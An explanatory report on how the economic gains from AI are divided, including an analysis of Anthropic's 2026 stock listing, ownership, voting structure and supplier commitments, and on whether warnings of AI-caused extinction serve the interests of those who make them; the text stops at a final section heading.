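# Who gains from AI, and whether warnings of human extinction serve vested interests

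## The two claims and how each can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the largest commercial bets ever made, and much of the public argument about it is over who profits. The best-known frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some frontier company leaders also say that AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Several signed a one-sentence statement to that effect in May 2023, and in September 2026 several called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

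These facts have prompted two accusations. One is that the gains from AI go to a few firms and their owners. The other is that warnings of extinction serve somebody's interest. The two need not go together, and some people believe only one.

The public is receptive to both claims. YouGov (2026) found in May that 64% of Americans think it unlikely that AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone, though someone who thinks this may still expect AI to benefit most people. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which big majorities named the companies' own power and the replacement of human workers as top motives for AI companies to encourage people to use AI. Neither poll is much evidence of who actually gains.

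### The claim about gains

The strong form of the claim is that only AI firms and their investors gain. A former communications chief at DeepMind takes roughly this view in Market Realist's *Ex-Google chief warns about major damage that AI can inflict* (2026), saying that only a global elite will benefit, on almost every front. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West, 2026) comes close to this view. In it, West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told a US Senate committee that AI had largely harmed American workers, consumers and small businesses over the past decade.

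The weak form of the claim is that firms and investors gain far more from AI than others do. Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, takes this view in Mint. Basu fears that a handful of super-wealthy people will use their control of AI to end democracy, and wants a special tax on their fortunes. Ian Goldin of Oxford takes a similar view in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, arguing that AI is concentrating income because the firms and skilled workers who do well from it cluster in a few places. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, emphasizes politics, arguing that AI's effects will be worse because it arrived in a country where a few billionaires already held enormous wealth and influence. Mena (2026), in *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind*, quotes the sociologist Manuel Pastor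 on the wealth accumulating among AI companies, their founders and their first employees. Rafizadeh, in *Will AI increase or ease inequality?*, expects a few companies to take most of the early profits, and those left out to then press for the gains to be shared more widely.

The strong form is easier to refute, because it is false if even one sizeable group of outsiders benefits overall. The weak form is harder to define precisely, because both "gain" and "far more" need a unit of measurement.

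### What there is to gain: one hundred dollars

An invented example shows the different things people call gains. A small exporter wants a contract translated but would never have ordered the job at the old price. Now a translation agency does it with an AI tool, and one employee checks the result. The exporter would have paid up to $100, but the agency charges $60. Out of that, it pays the employee $25 and the AI company $20, and keeps $15. The AI company pays $11 of its $20 to its chip supplier, which pays $2 of that to a shareholder.

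| Party | Slice of the $100 | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| User (the exporter) | $40 | Consumer surplus |
| Worker | $25 | Wages |
| Employer (the agency) | $15 | Profit, if the agency has no other costs |
| AI company | $9 | The rest of its fee after computing |
| Chip supplier | $9 | Costs and some economic rent |
| Shareholder of the chip supplier | $2 | A dividend |

The exporter's $40 is consumer surplus, the value a product has to its users beyond what they pay for it. It is the largest share in the table, but it doesn't appear in company accounts or national income figures.

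The labour share is the part of national income, or of a firm's output, that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The agency's own output on this job is $40, which is $60 less the $20 it spends on the tool. Of that, $25 goes to wages, so the labour share is 62.5%. Suppose on its older jobs, without the tool, the agency paid $20 in wages out of $25 of output, a share of 80%. The employee now earns more per job but labour's share has fallen, so a partisan can truthfully cite whichever fact suits their case.

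Profit is revenue minus costs, and people often confuse it with revenue. The AI company took in $20 and spent $11 of it on computing. If it also spent $12 on staff and research, it made a loss of $3. The share spent on computing matches Anthropic's, which was 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, including infrastructure, according to 凤凰网's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026; roughly, "Who has eaten the AI dividend?"). Anthropic also made a loss in 2025, with operating losses of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to figures cited in Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026).

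Economic rent is income above what was needed to produce a good or service, often due to scarcity or market power. If $5 would have covered all the chip supplier's costs, including an ordinary return to its investors, then $6 of its $11 is rent, and the shareholder's dividend comes out of that $6. A profit that only compensates investors for their money and risk contains no rent.

Accounts differ on which companies earn the rent in AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assigns it to model developers, on the grounds that anyone can hire broadly similar chips, so competition drives down the return on hardware, while a trained model and a trusted brand are hard to reproduce and command a markup. West points instead to the chipmakers, citing a report by the investment firm Bridgewater in which the profits of Nvidia and its peers make up a material part of AI's boost to GDP. Anthropic's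 losses in 2025 fit West's account better but don't prove it, since a company can charge a high markup on its current model and spend all of it on the next one.

The table leaves out capital gains, which are rises in the price of something one owns. If investors come to expect large profits from the AI company, its shares may double on the day it books its $3 loss. By Peterson's figures, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, $65 billion of it new money. Such a gain is today's price for slices the company has yet to receive, so adding it to the $100 would count the same money twice.

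Shareholders' gains can also vanish. Peterson calculated the sales that would justify the announced valuations of OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic. If investors require a return of 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, OpenAI needs about $1.32 trillion of annual revenue in ten years and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. If investors require 10% and 40% of revenue becomes free cash, the figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion. In the more demanding case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year. An early shareholder who sells before then keeps the gain whatever happens, and the buyer takes on the risk.

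How large a slice do the makers of a new technology usually keep? Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated it for the United States from 1948 to 2001. In the model behind the estimate, an invention cuts the cost of a product from C₀ to C₁, and the innovator sets the new price at

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where α is the fraction of the saving that the innovator can keep. Imitators then wear that fraction down year by year. Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth and put α at around 7% in the first year. With an assumed decay of 20% a year, innovators end up with about 2.2% of the total benefit. Other settings gave between 1.3% and 3.3%. Buyers got most of the benefit through lower prices.

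Applying the 2.2% estimate directly to AI would be rash. It excludes the ordinary return on investment, so it measures something close to rent, and it averages over very different industries. Drug companies, for example, appear to keep a substantial fraction of their products' value. Nordhaus expected companies in information industries to capture little because information is cheap to copy, but a model that stays on its maker's servers is harder to copy than an encyclopedia.

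If it did carry over, the strong form of the claim about gains would be false, but the weak form might still be true. Suppose AI created $1 trillion of value for Americans, and 10,000 founders, employees and investors divided 2.2% of it. They would get $2.2 million each. The other $978 billion would come to about $2,900 for each of 340 million people. The public would receive nearly all the value, but each insider would receive more than 700 times as much as each member of the public.

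### Four claims about warnings

The accusation that extinction warnings serve vested interests is really four accusations.

The sales claim is that companies warn of extinction because it makes their product look powerful and valuable. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a technology that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can both express alarm and advertise the product, whatever the speaker intends. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives an example from 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2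 too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway, and nothing much happened. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, identifies investors as the audience for these warnings.

Others think the warnings are bad marketing. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave will paralyse the customer and may destroy the human race. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings prompt politicians to call for pauses just when the companies must grow fast to justify their valuations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the laboratories that month as panicking that both parties might rush to slow or stop AI. These replies work well against the idea that fear sells chatbots to the public, but less well against Marx's version,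 since the power that frightens voters may attract investors. Investors also dislike moratoriums, though, so Marx's version depends on whether the warnings raise or lower the companies' value overall.

The barrier claim is that companies warn of extinction to obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Rules can do this by imposing fixed costs, which are harder for smaller companies to bear. If a law demands $10 million of safety testing for each large model, a company with $47 billion in annual revenue can easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank will give up. Some rules would fall hardest on makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because those makers cannot monitor or recall what they have released.

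The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now. O'Sullivan's examples in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* are software that dictates warehouse workers' every movement, low pay for content moderators, and biased algorithms. O'Sullivan complains that governments set up task forces for hypothetical systems while labour law falls behind. Many writers mix this claim with the sales claim, as Jones (2026) does in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Goldin similarly complains that the focus on national security and on racing China distracts from unemployment and cyberattacks.

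The delay claim, which comes from the opposite camp, is that fear of extinction holds back AI that would save or improve lives. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the debate into believers in existential risk, accelerationists and critics of present harms. It takes a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as the accelerationists' model text. In the manifesto, Andreessen describes growth as the source of everything good and the people who urge caution as obstacles to it.

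These claims are hard to reconcile. A warning that attracts investment funds more AI development, so anyone who holds both the sales claim and the delay claim needs to explain how the same warning could also slow AI. O'Sullivan writes that the story of superintelligence calls for massive investment and minimal regulation, yet according to the barrier claim, the story's whole purpose is to get regulation. The claims can be combined if the warning affects different audiences differently, or if its effects come at different times. It might raise money this year and bring a moratorium next year, or it might bring rules that slow small firms and leave large ones alone. Both explanations are coherent, but each needs its own evidence.

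### Capture, Baptists and bootleggers

The barrier claim draws on the older idea of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. An industry has much at stake in its own rules, while each member of the public has very little, so the industry puts in the effort and tends to get its way. It may want strict rules that keep newcomers out, but it may also want no rules, and talking a government out of regulating is capture too.

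In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another American economist, gave the example of local bans on selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. "Baptists and bootleggers" now describes any alliance between sincere moral campaigners and people who profit from the same rule. Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in a 2023 essay. The phrase doesn't imply that the campaigners are hypocrites, since Yandle's Baptists believe what they say. The bootleggers' profits also have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm.

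### When a speaker's interest matters

Even if every warning of extinction came from a marketing department, that would not show that AI is safe. Concluding that a statement is false because of its source is the genetic fallacy.

Some critics address the danger itself as well as the motives of those who warn of it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. But Seymour grants that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, are sincere, so the case against their warnings needs an argument about machines. He argues, perhaps wrongly, that a language model has no goals of its own of the kind that the extinction scenario requires.

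A speaker's interest does matter when their word is all we have. Testimony is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks some danger is 10% likely. A warning from an expert with no stake, who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, should raise the listener's estimate to 31%. If the expert profits from alarm, and would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, the estimate should rise only to 13%. If the expert would be equally likely to warn either way, it should stay at 10%. The estimate doesn't fall below 10% in any of these cases, so it is a mistake to conclude from a self-interested warning that the danger is smaller.

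Testimony against interest deserves extra weight for the same reason, but we have to know what the speaker's interest is. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Such remarks serve Hubinger's interest if they raise the price of Anthropic's shares, but go against it if they endanger the company's stock market listing, as Big Technology thinks they might. We can't tell which just from knowing that Anthropic pays Hubinger's salary.

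If others can check a speaker's experiment or argument, the speaker's vested interest largely stops mattering. So Jones's complaint that Coxon gave no evidence is stronger than any complaint about who stands to gain.

The same reason for doubt applies to people who deny the risk. The Nation (2026) reported that David Sacks, who was leading the Trump administration's AI policy, is a prolific investor in the industry, and investors in AI stand to lose if a government slows it. Whistleblowers can also advance their careers by speaking out. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but adds that none of this invalidates the warnings.

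### The tests

Testing the claim about gains requires specifying who receives how much, how the gain is measured, and when, since the early division may not last. Revenue does not measure profit, and neither measures consumer surplus. A finding that workers finish their tasks faster does not show who benefits from the time saved. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes this point about productivity research, which does not by itself identify how workers, firms and consumers divide the surplus.

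The claims about warnings call for other questions:

1. Who would profit if people believed the warning, and who would profit if they dismissed it?
2. When a particular rule was under debate, which side did each party lobby on?
3. What did the speaker give up by speaking?
4. Do people without a stake say the same?

Lobbying is better evidence than speeches because it costs money and concerns a specific text. If the barrier claim is right, companies that warn of extinction should support rules that burden smaller rivals. If they fight the rules that follow from their own warnings, that counts against the barrier claim but not the sales claim, because a company might well want the appeal of seeming dangerous without being regulated.

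It is harder to measure what a speaker gave up. A resignation can count for more if the speaker gave up a large shareholding by leaving. Axios reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months.

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which Smith reproduces, about a third of 800 published AI researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome a probability of 10% or more. Researchers have an interest in the importance of their field, but most of them own no part of a frontier AI company. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. O'Sullivan, also a critic of the story, traces it to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and none of them was selling AI products. The industry may have spread the fear and profited from it without inventing it.

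The distraction and delay claims are about effects, so motive doesn't matter. The distraction claim needs evidence that attention or law moved away from present harms, and the delay claim needs evidence that a useful system arrived later than it otherwise would have.

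## Who owns Anthropic after its 2026 stock market listing

For most of the AI boom, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies, so outsiders had to piece together who owned them from press reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, which names its large owners and sets out who can vote and what the company owes. Anthropic's prospectus gives the clearest view so far of who will gain if a frontier AI company succeeds.

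Anthropic's listing was the largest in history. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record in June with about $75 billion. Nearly all the shares were new, so $79.4 billion went to Anthropic before fees. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale: Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC Partners $500 million. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, but increased both the number of shares and the price while investors were worrying about an AI bubble, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026).

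### Owners

At $83 a share, Anthropic's outstanding stock was worth about $1.1 trillion, the figure used in the table. The total was about $1.5 trillion including stock options and other shares that the company had promised but not yet issued, many of them to employees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, gives the percentages for Amazon and Google. The other percentages are calculated from share counts and sale prices.

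| Owner | Part of the company | Value at $83 | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $160 billion | None |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | None |
| The seven founders | About 12.6% | $139 billion | About 61% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 7.4% | $81 billion | About 7% |
| Six other companies, from the private sale | 1.5% | $16 billion | None |
| Employees, venture firms, state funds and others | About half | About $550 billion | About 32% |

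Amazon owns more of Anthropic than all the founders combined. It made much of its investment through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but Amazon chose to stay under an ownership cap.

According to Financial Express's account of the prospectus, each founder held roughly 240 million shares before the listing and sold 3,378,378 of them. Each founder's remaining shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares in total. That is exactly seven times the number each founder sold, so the seven founders were the only existing owners who sold shares in the offering. Each received about $280 million before tax.

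Early investors made large paper gains. Menlo Ventures has invested about $1 billion since 2023, and its stake was worth more than $14 billion before the listing, according to figures collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Spark Capital's $777 million investment had grown to about $7 billion.

### Votes

Anthropic's founders control most of the vote on general shareholder matters, though they own a minority of the stock. They jointly hold a single special share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of that vote and no claim on profits. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. The ordinary shares, including those the public bought, carry the other 49.9%. Each founder also owns ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the total vote, which brings the founders' combined share of the vote to about 61%. Amazon, Google and the other technology companies hold Class N stock, which has the same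 claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters.

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust has places for five trustees, and the sitting trustees choose new ones. Financial Express describes the trust's purpose as keeping the company from focusing only on making money for shareholders, and the trust's special share pays it nothing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance with no particular focus on AI safety.

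These arrangements affect who controls Anthropic more than who profits from it. If the company's value doubles, a retiree with ten shares doubles their money just as a founder does. But the retiree can't make the company pay a dividend or stop the founders from giving up profit for some other purpose. Slowing AI development would be one such purpose, though Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out doing so alone. The last column of the table supports Basu's worry about concentrated power more than the middle columns do.

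### Payments to suppliers

Shareholders have a claim only on what is left after Anthropic meets its other obligations. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. According to Business Today, more than $450 billion is due before 2030 and another $450 billion between then and 2045. The total is nearly as large as the company's market value. It has more than doubled since early 2026, when it was $417 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

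Much of this money goes to companies that also own part of Anthropic. Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud. Reuters calculated that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales that went through them, so Amazon would keep about $16. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic spent $18.8 billion, or 57% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure. At that rate, another $57 would go to cloud companies and chipmakers, possibly including Amazon. That would leave $27 for staff, research and everything else. Amazon also owns 14.6% of any profit that remains.

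Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment, and has now bought its shares. Some of the $26 billion private sale was money that suppliers had already promised in another form. Google's $10 billion halved the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier commitment. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights, such as over what happens if Anthropic misses its rent, but that this doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

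The suppliers will spend most of the $900 billion on building and powering data centres and making chips, rather than keep it as profit. That spending is income for other people, from the builders of the data centres to the workers in the chip factories.

Anthropic's published losses are a poor guide to who is gaining. Most of the $80 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026 was a paper gain for investors who held its convertible notes. Mowshowitz explains that the notes became worth more as Anthropic's value rose, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Its operating loss, which excludes such revaluations, was $1.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. Business Today blames the net loss largely on computing, which can't be right because Anthropic spent less than $20 billion on computing in nine months.

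### Savers who own Anthropic without choosing it

Many people now own a little of Anthropic through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list in proportion to its size. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds would need to buy roughly $19 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. That is nearly a quarter of what the public offering raised.

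These savers also own some of Anthropic through Amazon and Google. Based on the offer price and the two companies' market values on 16 November, $1,000 of Amazon stock included about $57 of Anthropic, and $1,000 of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, included about $42. This indirect ownership began well before the listing. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

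Some pension funds invested in Anthropic directly. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined a funding round in September 2025 that valued the company at $183 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic gets $13Bn in latest round, valuation triples to $183Bn* (2025). The plan pays pensions by a formula, so a good investment makes the fund safer and may keep contributions down without making any teacher rich.

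Most savers had no such access, and Anthropic's value had already risen about sixfold between that round and the listing, though part of the increase was new money from investors. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) uses a model to show why access matters. In each period, there is some chance of a sudden advance in AI that shifts income from ordinary households to the owners of AI. Households can protect themselves by buying shares in listed AI companies, which pay more after such an advance, and this demand pushes up the share price. But some AI equity is private and households can't buy it, so they can never insure themselves completely. A listing like Anthropic's reduces this problem, at least for households with money to invest.

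### Who would receive a trillion dollars

How much a household gains when share prices rise depends on how much stock it owns. In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of American households held 1.1% of the stock and mutual fund shares that households own, and the next 40% held 11.6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Motley Fool, also using Federal Reserve data, puts the richest 1% at 50%, which leaves 37.3% for the rest of the top tenth. Suppose the value of this stock rises by $1 trillion and there are 134 million households.

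| Households, by wealth | Part of the stock | Gain for the group | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $500 billion | $373,000 |
| Next 9% | 37.3% | $373 billion | $31,000 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $116 billion | $2,200 |
| Poorer half | 1.1% | $11 billion | $160 |

The gap is wider in second-quarter figures from Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, which give 50.9% for the richest 1% and 0.6% for the poorer half. The latter would cut the last row to about $90 per household. The article is promotional, but its figures roughly match the ratio in Duprey's *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026), whereas the first-quarter figures imply a ratio of about 45. The poorer half's share is uncertain in any case, because the underlying household survey takes place only every three years and the quarterly figures since the last one are forecasts, according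 to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

The table probably overstates the concentration because it leaves out workplace retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. The money in these accounts is spread much more evenly. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 0.1% hold 1.2% of it (*Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026), and the rest of the richest 1% hold 10.6%. If a quarter of the trillion dollars went into these accounts, the share of the richest 1% would fall from 50% to about 40%.

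Even so, a rise in share prices makes American wealth more unequal, because stock is more concentrated than household wealth as a whole. The richest 1% hold 32.5% of all household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

The table also shows a problem with the strong claim that only AI firms and their investors gain from AI. In 2022, 58% of American families owned some stock, counting retirement accounts and funds, though only 21% held shares in individual companies directly. If all of those families count as investors, the group said to gain includes most of the country. If "investors" means only founders, venture firms and early employees, the claim is false, because AI has enriched a much larger group. Stock held by the roughly 12 million households just below the richest 1% rose from $20.6 trillion to $24.0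 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). AI did not cause all of that rise, but these households are mostly well-off professionals and retirees, and few of them have anything to do with AI companies.

The weak form is much better supported. On the first-quarter figures, a household in the richest 1% gains over 2,000 times as much from the trillion dollars as a household in the poorer half.

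### What investors can lose

Investors usually defend themselves by saying they could lose everything, which is a fair point for those who bought on the stock market. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares when they opened at $111.50 on the first day had lost 20% by the next day's close, at $88.91. If AI revenue disappoints, Anthropic will still owe its suppliers, and shareholders will get whatever is left.

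The losses would spread widely too. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A $1 trillion fall in these holdings would take $373,000 from the average household in the richest 1% and $160 from one in the poorer half, so those who gain most from the boom would also lose the most in a crash. These figures cover only direct losses, and people who own no stock can still lose their jobs in the recession that follows.

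Whether the early investors' profits are economic rent also depends on how risky their investments were. Menlo's $1 billion became $14 billion. If Menlo had one chance in fourteen of that result and would otherwise have lost everything, it would only have broken even on average, and the profit would contain no rent. If its chances were one in three, most of the profit was rent, because it was more than Menlo needed to make the bet worthwhile. Nobody can observe the odds in 2023. Looking only at Anthropic makes them seem better than they were, because it leaves out the AI start-ups that failed.

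The defence is weaker for the founders. They took a risk in 2021 by starting a company that might have failed. But each has now received $280 million in cash, which they will keep however far the share price falls.

### Shares that may reach the public

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charity, Asianet Newsable reports. At the offer price, each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion, and together they would give away about $111 billion. If they carry this out, most of their gain will go to other people, and any account of who profits from AI that omits the pledge will greatly overstate the founders' share.

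Until the founders hand over the shares they have pledged, they still own them. Some Anthropic stock has already moved into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors permanently give up ownership of what they put in but can still advise where the money should go, and US law sets no deadline for spending it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can vote 4.6 million shares held in such funds, worth about $380 million at the offer price.

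The seven founders also decide who benefits from their gifts. Each may choose malaria nets, a university or an AI safety group, and voters have no say. Taxing the same wealth would give voters a say but raise less money. If the founders sold $111 billion of shares and paid the top federal rate of 23.8% on the gain, the Treasury would get about $26 billion, roughly a quarter of what the gifts would provide for charitable use.

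OpenAI has a more formal arrangement. When it restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its board. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, though OpenAI has issued new shares since the restructuring and the foundation's percentage is probably lower now. Even a 20% stake would be worth more than Anthropic's founders have pledged. The foundation already owns its shares, so the money doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. But its directors choose which causes to fund, as Anthropic's founders will, and the public elects neither group.

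Public wealth funds hold shares on behalf of a whole population, and some already own part of Anthropic. GIC (2026), which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, has reportedly invested $4.5 billion, and Singapore's government can spend part of the expected return on those reserves. Qatar's state fund invested in 2025. A fund can also pay people directly. Alaska has sent residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue.

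If an American fund of this kind owned all of Anthropic, valued at $1.1 trillion, and paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $130 a year. With a more realistic 10% of the company, each would get about $13. At today's values, then, a stake in one AI company would do very little for the average household. A useful fund would have to own a large part of the AI industry or wait for the industry to become far more valuable.

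Economists who favour such schemes mostly have that second possibility in mind. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the options for a world in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the paper's model, production needs physical equipment and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all of it, thinking becomes plentiful and the supply of equipment limits production, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the chips, data centres and robots. Taxes on wages would then raise almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at this capital would reduce inequality for long. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the assets. Another is a universal basic income that is funded by taxing capital and rises with capital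 income.

If hardware is the scarce asset, as in their model, a public fund that bought only AI developers might own the wrong companies and would do better to own the hardware suppliers too. Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments are largely promises to pay for the use of other companies' hardware.

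## What users of free and cheap AI assistants gain

Most people who use AI own little or no stock in the companies that make it, and most don't pay for it. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America figures in New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers worldwide make up only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Because free users pay nothing, the whole benefit they get from, say, help understanding a lease is consumer surplus.

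The best-known estimate of this benefit is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field. It puts American consumer surplus from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at $172 billion a year in early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The study behind it is by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, who give the earlier figure as $116 billion because they count 99 million users for that year rather than 95 million. A later survey raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

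### How to price a free tool

In March 2026 the researchers surveyed about 1,900 American users of generative AI. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for one amount picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Someone who refuses $50 values a month of access at more than $50.

One answer says little about one person, but together the answers show what share of users would refuse each amount. In figures that Collis presented for 2024, 56% of users refused $1, 28% refused $55 and 12% refused $400. The researchers fit a smooth curve to these shares, and the average value per user is the area under it:

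average value = ∫ S(p) dp, from p = $0 to p = $500,

where S(p) is the share of users who would refuse p dollars. If 28% of users refuse $55, the fifty-fifth dollar of value exists for 28% of users and adds 28 cents to the average. Adding up every dollar from the first to the five-hundredth gave an average of $124.50 a month in 2026.

A separate survey found that 56% of American adults use generative AI. Applying that rate to people aged 18 to 64 gives 115.3 million users. At $124.50 per user per month, the total is about $172 billion a year, excluding users who are 65 or older.

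Because respondents already have the tools, the survey measures how much money they would accept to give them up. Subscribers' answers should account for the fee they would save. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the companies could not collect $172 billion by charging for what is now free.

### What the estimate can and cannot measure

Users value the tools very unevenly. Half of them would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, which is under $140 a year, and this half accounts for less than 5% of the total surplus. The 12% who refused even $500 account for about half of it, though the researchers counted none of them at more than $500. The total is too low if some of them would really want $2,000, and too high if some refused because they disliked the question.

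Many of the high values probably reflect the use of AI at work. Almost half of the respondents use AI in their jobs, and a freelancer who would lose a client without it has good reason to refuse $500 to give it up. Some of the consumer surplus is wages or profit, so adding it to estimates of what workers and employers gain would count it twice.

The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go without AI. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers had earlier checked the general method against experiments with real stakes, but the AI study has no such check. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and may be unusually keen on AI. A quarter of them had paid subscriptions, though employers paid for some of these.

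A deeper problem is that people may value a product they wish did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that American students who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access. But the same students would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. The most common reason they gave for using an app they wished did not exist was fear of missing out.

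AI assistants are less social than TikTok, but a job applicant may use one mainly because other applicants do. If everyone's cover letter improves, no applicant has a better chance of getting the job, but each would still want payment to give up the assistant. The AI survey covered only the case where one person loses access and others keep it, so its results can't separate the value of keeping up with others from the value people would still place on access if everyone lost it together.

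### Users' gains and the companies' revenue

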